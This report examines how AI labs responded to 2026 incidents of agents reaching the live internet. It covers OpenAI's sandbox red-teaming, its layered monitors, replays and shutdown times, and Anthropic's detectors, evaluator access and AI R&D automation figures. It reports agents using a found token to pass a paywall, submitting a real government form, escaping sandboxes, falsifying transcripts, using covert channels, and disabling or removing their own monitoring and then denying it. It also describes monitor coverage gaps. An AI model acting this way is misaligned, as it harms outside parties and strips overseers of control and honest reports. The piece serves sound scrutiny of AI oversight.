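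Employees' agents clearly had live internet access. One researcher was using Mythos 5 to collect public data for a statistics project. The model found that a state agency's dashboard gives every visitor an access token, requested one, and used it to query a database that normally requires a fee. In late October, Anthropic confirmed that the state was Georgia. It said that the model hadn't entered the voter registration system or changed any voting records, and that the company had since added measures "to block these kinds of actions", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation*. Blocking a type of action is much narrower than cutting off internet access, and it lets employees keep using agents for online research.

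UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*, citing TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic also plans to move internal agents to centralized infrastructure with robust isolation and to monitor them more frequently with safety classifiers. In August, the company had identified a related problem and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Centralization would help because, when employees can set up agents separately, the safest configuration protects only those who choose it. The plan doesn't mean these agents will work offline.

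### How the scope compares with OpenAI's

| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No live internet for frontier models | No announced cutoff; clusters block outbound traffic by default |
| Internal evaluations | "Most evaluation" does not need live internet; exceptions unclear | No live internet, until monitoring proves reliable |
| Evaluations by outside testers | No separate public rule known | Cyber tests offline by default; internet access case by case |
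| Use by employees | Wider access after a safety review, with monitoring | No announced cutoff; monitoring of most use and blocks on some actions |
| Use by customers | Customers often choose the network settings | No change announced |

OpenAI and Anthropic were each strictest in the setting where they had most recently had trouble. OpenAI's model escaped during training in September, and most of Anthropic's known cases arose in evaluations. These priorities are understandable, but they leave each company exposed to the kind of failure the other has already had.

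Anthropic's own research also gives it a reason to keep training offline. In April, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal and outside systems. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as much. The company takes this as evidence that cleaning up its environments prevents worse behavior, and it probably does help. But Anthropic also acknowledges that flawed environments still get through and that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. As long as that happens, some models will train on tasks that reward them for getting around restrictions, and with an open connection they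 could do so on other people's websites.

The best argument for Anthropic's narrower approach is that the default block may already keep nearly all training offline, in which case an announcement would add little. Anthropic could show whether this is true by publishing how many training environments have an exception and what those environments can reach.

Anthropic warns in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behavior isn't a security control, and advises customers to limit network access to the destinations an agent needs, as Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports. Anthropic's critics would apply the same principle to training. Customers should also review their agents' network permissions regularly, because permission to connect to a site covers everything the agent might do there. For example, an agent allowed to read a government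 web page can generally also submit the form on it.

### What offline evaluations give up

Anthropic notes that developers usually compare models on public web-search benchmarks that run on the live internet by default. If a developer runs one on stored pages instead, its score may no longer be comparable with a competitor's, and dropping the benchmark would leave customers and researchers with one less way to compare models.

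The harder tasks are also harder to reproduce offline. To copy the university's analysis tool or the Georgia dashboard, a lab would have to rebuild the software behind the page, including its errors, and repeat this for every site in the test.

A failed simulation can also put outsiders at risk. In one of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. Without a live connection, the same failure would only have spoiled the test.

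Offline evaluations could make some of these habits harder to discover. Anthropic learned that its models would exploit a badly written script or take a token from a settings file because the models encountered real ones. If it tests only on tidy copies, customers, whose versions of Claude remain connected, may be the first to see such behavior. This is a serious drawback, but it doesn't justify experimenting on websites whose owners never agreed to take part. A lab could set up its own servers with realistic flaws, or ask website owners for permission and let the model reach only those sites, though both options take more work than an open connection.

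### Google, Meta, xAI and other developers

Google and Meta also had incidents in tests by Irregular, but neither is known to have published a rule since then on live internet access in training or testing. Neither is known to have announced contractor duties like those Anthropic set in August, whether for Irregular or for others. xAI is not known to have commented publicly on either subject. All three companies signed the White House Accord in September, but its provisions are general and include no rule on network access.

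Chinese developers, Microsoft and Amazon have also made no known public commitment to keep frontier models off the live internet during training or evaluation.

These companies may limit their models' network access without saying so. In April, Anthropic began a security effort that included blocking outbound traffic by default, but it didn't describe the block publicly until the end of August. For several months, an outsider relying on the company's announcements could have concluded that it had no such limit. Companies may also keep network settings confidential to avoid helping attackers, and a developer that already trains offline to protect its weights may see nothing to announce. But customers and regulators can't hold a company to a rule it hasn't published, and they may not notice if it drops the rule.

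The gap at Google and Meta matters more because they share a contractor, Irregular, with Anthropic. Anthropic's partners have to follow its practices only when they test Anthropic's models. Irregular could use the same sealed environment for every client, which would be simpler than maintaining several standards and would also protect outsiders during Google's and Meta's tests. But unless those companies require it, Irregular can decide whether to do so, and a client that wants a more realistic test could ask it to leave the connection open.

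## Tests of whether the new limits hold

The companies that set the new limits have also run most of the tests. OpenAI had its own agents attack the training environment and replayed the July incident to its monitors. Anthropic tried its detectors on past cases. Outside researchers have examined OpenAI's monitoring, but only as it stood in July, before most of the changes.

### Attacks on the training environment

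During the pause that began on 20 September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, then unreleased, and an internal frontier model. They worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure, and OpenAI gave them the source code, the settings and documentation of potential vulnerabilities.

The agents had to reach the internet, cross a security boundary inside OpenAI's network, or pass messages between environments meant to be separate. To simulate a failure of the first defenses, some tests started the agent outside its sandbox, with monitoring bypassed and full control of the server, and had it try to reach the internet from there. Without such tests, a weak perimeter could go unnoticed behind a strong sandbox because no agent would reach it.

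TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Many of the transcripts from the July incident ran to millions of tokens each, so the campaign's total is equivalent to tens of thousands of such transcripts. That is a lot of effort, but it doesn't show how many separate attempts the agents made or how much those attempts differed.

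The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that weaknesses in open-source software and in its own services let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. Almost every service that OpenAI had left connected turned out to have a flaw.

The agents also sent messages through four covert channels, each relying on something the separate environments shared. In most of the tests, the researchers had pointed out the channel or supplied a method for using it, and most of the channels were slow and awkward. The tests show that such communication is possible, but they provide much less evidence about whether agents would discover it unaided.

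OpenAI contributed patches to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. One flaw was in a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realizing it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A lab that had installed every official release would still have had the flaw.

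OpenAI's main reassurance, as The Tribune reports it, is that none of the ways its agents found to get online was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This still allows for an easy route that the monitors would notice, or a hidden route that takes more work. TechCentral.ie's summary goes further than OpenAI's statement, reporting that the monitors currently catch every attempt to bypass security. OpenAI's statement also implies that containment depends partly on monitoring, since an easy but visible route is safe only if someone stops the agent in time.

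The test was harsher than real training in that the attackers started with the infrastructure's source code, which a model in training wouldn't normally have. But it was easier on the defenses in other ways. OpenAI chose the targets, and the copy of the infrastructure contained only the mistakes that existed when it was made. Configuration errors like the one that caused the September escape can appear after a test. The attackers were also no stronger than OpenAI's current models, and the company acknowledges that later models may find weaknesses that these missed.

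OpenAI now requires a simulated attack campaign before each frontier training run, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. If OpenAI published how many attacks each campaign attempted, how many succeeded and how many of the successful ones its monitors caught, outsiders could see whether the defenses were keeping up with the models.

### Replaying the July incident

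The hacking evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behavior. OpenAI acknowledged this on 29 October, when it described its monitoring system, which it had expanded since the attack.

The system starts with checks that need little computing power and uses more on cases that look suspicious. It first runs activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to flag too much rather than too little. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent goes through the full history and can run code in a sandbox. For sensitive workloads, another automated step compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The comparison guards against falsified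 transcripts like those from July.

OpenAI is still studying whether the probes recognize unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, so it also sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to the reviewer model. This sample is more likely to include misbehavior that an agent repeats. If OpenAI samples each action independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of 20 harmful actions missed by the probes reaches the reviewer, compared with 5% for a single action.

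OpenAI tested the new monitors by replaying the agents' recorded behavior from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to step in "well before our models were able to access external services", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

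A replay uses misbehavior that actually happened, endangers nobody and is easy to repeat whenever the monitors change. But the agents in a recording can't react. A live agent might notice that its actions had been blocked or flagged and try a less obvious approach, or attack the monitor itself. OpenAI also built the expanded system after studying this incident in detail, so catching it in a replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch a new kind of misbehavior.

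A replay also does not test the staff. A replay that counts alerts would score 27 June as a success, even though the staff who investigated the alert let the run continue. Nor does it measure how often the monitors flag ordinary work, which matters a great deal in hacking evaluations, where ordinary work looks hostile. A monitor that flagged every such evaluation would pass the replay, but its alerts would soon be useless to the people receiving them.

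OpenAI could learn more from a drill whose timing the responders didn't know in advance. A closely controlled agent would try to reach a decoy server that OpenAI owns, and the company would time each step until the agent stopped.

### From alert to shutdown

The escape on 20 September was an unplanned version of such a drill. According to OpenAI's October account, the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet* (2026) reports that the training run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and that someone needed more than two hours to stop it by hand. Clubic reports that the model kept working for almost two and a half hours.

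| Step | Reported time | Time since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors raise an alert | Within 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes |
| A person begins to review it | 3 minutes later | Up to 18 minutes |
| Automatic stop | Failed | |
| Manual stop | More than 2 hours, or almost 2.5 hours | Between just over 2 hours and about 2 hours 50 minutes |

The range in the last row is wide, possibly because the accounts use different starting points. Clubic, for instance, reports that the alert arrived less than 12 minutes after the outside chatbot's first reply. Whichever starting point is used, detection and the first human response took up only a small part of the interval, and a person already knew about the alert for nearly all the rest.

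OpenAI says its newer stop control works within 35 seconds of an instruction. With the September alert times, the agent would have been stopped after 18 minutes and 35 seconds if the reviewer had given the instruction immediately. But a reviewer normally needs time to decide, and OpenAI's August rules allow up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If the alert came after 15 minutes and the reviewer used all 30, the agent would have about 45 minutes before it was stopped.

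In September the model had time to send the chatbot at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack covers far more activity, about 17,600 actions over four to five days, or roughly 150 to 180 an hour across hundreds of agents. At that rate, agents would take about 50 actions before the fastest possible stop and more than 400 in two hours and 50 minutes. These estimates are rough because the activity came in bursts. The number of actions is also a poor guide to harm. A faster shutdown limits a long attack, but a single request can leak a password before the shutdown takes effect.

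Stopping a model's output also may not stop programs the agent has already started, and files it has uploaded stay where they are. OpenAI's 35 seconds covers the model's output, and no outsider is known to have timed it.

Two other figures would help in judging the September response: how long the reviewer took to decide that the run had to stop, excluding the time taken to stop it, and how many alerts the same staff were handling that day. OpenAI would also need to explain why the automatic stop failed before anyone could tell whether the new control would have worked in its place.

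The September alert is still better evidence for the monitors than the replay, because the model took a route OpenAI hadn't anticipated and the alert came during the run. But it is one case, and it is known because the monitors caught it. An average response time calculated from detected escapes leaves out the undetected ones. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents since it began a broad review in July, so the incidents noticed at the time may be a small share of the total.

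Agents can also weaken the monitoring. Clubic reports that in early October an OpenAI agent working on an internal programming task disabled alerts to the security team, and another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it. OpenAI concluded that both had considered whether to keep the safeguards but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. A test can't detect this problem if its designers assume the monitor is switched on.

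### Detectors and the cases they came from

When Anthropic tested its detectors on the cases in its October report, they blocked every one. This was a sensible first check, but it is weak evidence that the detectors will catch new cases. A developer who has studied a failure can keep adjusting a detector until it catches that failure, and the detector may then recognize the details of the case instead of the underlying behavior. For example, a detector adjusted to catch an invented tip to the police might miss an invented complaint to a hospital.

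The usual remedy is to build the detector on one set of cases and test it on another that played no part in the design. Even then, a perfect score on a small set is weak evidence. A detector that misses a quarter of new cases would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. To be reasonably confident that a detector misses fewer than one in a hundred, a lab would need it to catch all of about 300 unseen cases, and those cases would have to resemble the ones that come up later.

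Anthropic is still searching old transcripts for incidents, and each new one could serve as an unseen test case if the company ran the detector on it and recorded the result before changing the detector. Anthropic would also need to report how often the detector blocks harmless work. A detector that blocked every form submission would have stopped the police tip, but it would also block so much harmless work that employees would soon want it switched off.

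### What outsiders have checked

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and others have called for independent checks. Transluce stands to do some of this work itself, but the reasons for independent checks hold regardless. A company that tests the limits it has set decides what to attack, when to stop looking and which results to publish. It also loses money while a bad result keeps training on hold.

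Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside the companies. For this pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

The closest thing to an independent test of the newer safeguards took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities, including ways for an agent to avoid monitoring or exceed its intended permissions. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards,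 but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

They also estimated how much of the activity the monitors could cover. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring for models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The remaining 6% to 25% or so would have gone unmonitored however good the monitors were. The estimate describes the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI claimed in October that it monitors all internal Codex traffic, so it may have closed much of this gap, but nobody outside the company has repeated the measurement.

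The exercise produced a 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose on their own what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Anthropic's arrangement with METR followed in October. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which it linked to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

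| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | One run; a broader test of the monitors still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
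| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of an employee's access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can choose which of its staff Apollo's assessors speak to and can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* adds that the assessors can't use OpenAI's internal Slack and that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety practices. The same commentary considers the projects worthwhile and the assessors well chosen. It also quotes three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, who regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are in dispute with the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside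 auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week there.

The labs have reasons for caution, since an evaluator might later work for a rival and each additional account with deep access gives thieves another way in. But labs already face these risks with their own employees and manage them with contracts, company devices and logs. The researchers in the summer pilot used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Controls like these make it harder for evaluators to take material away and don't limit what they can examine.

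Apollo's publication terms are better than the summer pilot's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from the reports, but it can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions, and it can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said.

None of the four assessments focuses mainly on the sandboxes or the network perimeter. Apollo's work and a second METR test of the monitors could show whether OpenAI would notice an escape, but the claim that an agent has no easy, hidden way out still rests on OpenAI's own red-teaming. To check that claim, an outside team would need the same source code and copies of the infrastructure that OpenAI gave its agents, enough computing power for a serious attempt, and the right to publish how many of its attacks succeeded.

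## How much of the labs' code AI writes

AI models now write most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. The labs measure AI's role in lines of code, tasks, or hours that agents run, and these measures are easy to confuse. None of them separates out the software that trains and tests models.

### Lines of code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production software that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the count conservative because its attribution system has gaps and because other programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

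Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. Earlier, in March 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, articles reported him as saying that this was true at Anthropic, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that it wasn't. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% for the whole company, according to Fortune (2026).

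The share of lines doesn't show who decided what the code should do. An engineer can work out a design in detail and have Claude write the code, or describe a problem in one sentence and let Claude find the solution. Either way, the lines count as Claude's. Long-winded code also counts for more than concise code that does the same job.

AI's share of new code at Google has risen from 25% to 75%. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, announced the 25% figure to investors in October 2024 and said that engineers review and accept the AI-generated code. Much of Google's code runs its search engine, phones and cloud services, so these percentages are a poor guide to AI's share of the code at Google DeepMind, its AI lab.

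### Tasks that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, rates research and development tasks by how much of the work Claude does. Its scale comes from Epoch AI, whose first attempt at a full list of AI research work has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes the main levels:

- **AL0:** AI plays no part.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
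- **AL4, "leads":** AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI works with no human in the loop.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude "collaborates" on about 90% of the work, but that figure includes the 26% it leads. Claude collaborated without leading (AL3) on about two thirds of the work.

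According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Work that leaves few written traces is hard to rate this way. Anthropic also notes that it used its own models for the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own contribution.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the underlying change. If Claude's share of a typical task grew from 60% to 75%, and the raters counted Claude as leading a task at 70% or above, the index would go from near 0% to near 100%, even though Claude's share had grown by only a quarter.

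OpenAI doesn't publish a share of AI-written code. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every human workday. This ratio measures how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent solving the problem.

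OpenAI also classified the agents' output by purpose, using Epoch AI's list of categories. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and had grown by August. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the output.

### One codebase, three percentages

A single codebase can be 80% AI-written, 26% AI-led and 0% fully autonomous. Suppose a team completes 100 equally important tasks in a month and merges 100,000 lines of code.

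| Level | Tasks | Lines merged | Lines Claude wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AL4, Claude leads | 26 | 40,000 | 38,000 |
| AL3, Claude collaborates | 66 | 50,000 | 41,000 |
| AL2 or lower | 8 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 100 | 100,000 | 80,000 |

One of the AL3 tasks is to repair a grader that gives full marks to a model for deleting the tests it was supposed to pass. An engineer finds the fault, decides on a new scoring rule, asks Claude to implement it, and corrects the result twice. The engineer directs the work throughout, although Claude writes nearly all the lines.

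In one AL4 task, an engineer asks Claude to find out why a training job keeps crashing. Claude finds the cause, then writes and tests a fix, and the engineer approves it. For the task to reach AL5, Claude would have to notice the crash, decide it needed fixing, and deploy the fix without anyone's involvement.

One percentage can also change without the other. If Claude wrote twice as many lines for the same tasks, its share of the code would rise from 80% to 89%, but it would still lead 26% of the tasks.

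### Product code and research code

Labs write code for training and research, and much of their other code goes into products such as chatbots. The published figures don't cover these two kinds of code equally.

| Measure | Latest value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | Over 80%, May 2026 | Production code across the company, with no breakdown |
| Anthropic, code of Claude Code | About 90%, January 2026 | One product |
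| Google, new code | 75% | The whole company, including many products unrelated to AI research |
| Anthropic, tasks Claude leads | 26%, August 2026 | AI research and development, including work other than coding |
| OpenAI, agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1, August 2026 | The research organization, including infrastructure staff and managers |

Anthropic's 80% figure puts almost no limit on the share of its training and research code that Claude writes. If such code made up a tenth of all merged lines, the company-wide figure could be 80% whether Claude wrote all of it or none of it. The index is more relevant because it covers only AI R&D, but it doesn't measure a share of code.

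The only published figures specifically about training code come from a test. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't mean that Claude can make a real training run 52 times as fast. The figures are better evidence of how quickly the models are improving at this task.

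### More code and faster research

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of the job. A researcher who spends half the week coding and half deciding what to try can at most double their pace, even if the code appears instantly.

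In a July note, METR (2026) modelled two ways code output could grow eightfold. In the first, coding becomes at least 23 times as fast, but more code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers shift their time to that work and end up 2.75 times as productive. In the second, code can largely replace the other work, so researchers spend almost all their time coding, and a smaller coding speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. The amount of code alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

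Staff estimates are no more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's survey of AI users, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR also criticized a different staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February Risk Report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other problems.

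### How good the agents' research is

Agents do best when someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

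Choosing the next step in an open-ended investigation is harder to score. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked models what they would have done instead. A Claude judge, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

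OpenAI's agents still need help with ordinary research work. OpenAI reports that someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention could be a short answer to a question or a complete change of plan, so the figure doesn't show how much the agent contributed to the success. But it does suggest that the "human direction" in OpenAI's definition of an intern involves more than setting the task.

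Together, these results are consistent with an agent that can do most of a project's coding but is less reliable at choosing the next step when the goal is open-ended. This weakness matters more for training and research code than for many products, because a badly designed experiment may run without errors and produce a convincing wrong answer.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called an overall speedup above 2x "plausible". METR, which saw the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's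 leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

METR gave its own answer on 5 November, after examining internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing roughly 15 employees. It found that scores on Anthropic's combined capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Human researchers remained in control, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to their use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

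Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. Most of the benchmark tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

Even if the pace has doubled, AI may not have caused all of the increase. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the earlier rate. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of the confidence interval. AI may therefore have doubled Anthropic's pace, but the published evidence doesn't establish this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless found it plausible that the company's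 July models had crossed its early warning threshold.

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a much larger gain than the gain in benchmark scores. They may be overestimating. If they are right about their own tasks, most of the gain has not yet appeared in the models' scores, possibly because the extra work is held up by a lack of computing power or decisions.

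### What outsiders can check

The percentages of AI-written code and AI-led work are all self-reported, and no outsider is known to have checked them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) goes further than any company announcement, but it relied on data that Anthropic supplied. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

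That is a reasonable case for withholding research methods, but a much weaker one for withholding simple totals. A lab could publish the AI-written share of its graders, monitors and network rules without revealing how they work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs track both how much AI research is automated and whether human oversight keeps up. For now, the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward self-improving AI.

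No lab is known to publish the share of AI-written code that a person reads before it is merged. Google comes closest by saying that engineers review and accept the code, but it gives no figure. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes and acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. A team that spent an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much at the same speed. A lab could estimate the share of AI-written code that people read from its review records, though an approval doesn't prove that the reviewer read the code.

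## Limits on models that write the labs' own code

No frontier lab is known to forbid its models from writing training or research code, or to cap the share they may write. The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published cover who or what checks an agent's work and what the agent can access while it works. Both companies publish automation figures, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds that neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits. That finding doesn't cover Google, Meta or xAI, which may have internal rules. Google has said that its engineers review and accept AI-generated code, which is also a rule about who checks the work.

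Labs sometimes stop a particular model from doing internal work, including writing code. OpenAI did this in a case it disclosed in July 2026. In April, Anthropic froze its RL environments for a month, which stopped changes by both people and models. Each measure responded to a specific problem, and work resumed once the company thought it had fixed it.

Under a simple cap that let models write only half of a lab's lines, engineers could type routine configuration files by hand and leave the graders entirely to a model. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but participants doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people fear. A rule about particular parts of the codebase would be better targeted. For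 example, a lab could require a person to write or fully read every change to a grader, a monitor or a network rule. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have published such a rule.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written training and research code | No known ban or cap | No known ban or cap |
| Checks while an agent works | Auto-Review for all internal Codex use | Sandboxes or blocking classifiers for the most autonomous agents |
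| Checks before merging | More than one person "should" approve changes to critical infrastructure | Automated review of changes to infrastructure code |
| Monitoring | All internal Codex use | Most internal use of frontier agents, after the fact |
| Protected code | Separate systems for the most sensitive projects | Agreed specification for training environments and rewards |
| Internet and internal systems | Wider access after a safety review | No announced cutoff; centralized infrastructure planned |

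### How OpenAI supervises Codex

OpenAI's staff do much of their coding with Codex, and two automated systems check what it does. The first, Auto-Review, can block an agent's actions, including attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI requires it for all internal Codex use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

The second is the layered monitoring system that OpenAI described in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that internal Codex traffic skips the lightweight first screening and goes straight to a reviewer model. The reviewer checks for deception and unauthorized actions each time the agent finishes a turn, and whenever the agent summarizes its earlier work to free up space in its memory. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. This would help with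 agents that work for hours before reporting back, because a check at the end of a turn can come long after the damage.

These systems matter more when an agent can do everything its user can. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research found flaws during their summer pilot, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors and another that might have let Codex agents act with their users' full permissions. If an engineer was allowed to change network rules, the second flaw might have let the engineer's agent change them too.

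It is less clear which parts of its codebase OpenAI protects. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository, where employees could read technical details of unrelated projects. Reuters' sources also said that researchers often modified internal testing tools without rigorously checking the security of each change. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects are in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared repository doesn't contain its model weights or all of its critical information.

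The unnamed sources worried mainly about spies and leaks. Shared repositories are also common in large software companies because they make code easier to reuse. But an agent can read a repository much faster than an employee can. If it may also propose changes across the repository, someone has to notice when a change affects a test or monitor that other teams depend on.

### Five months of alerts

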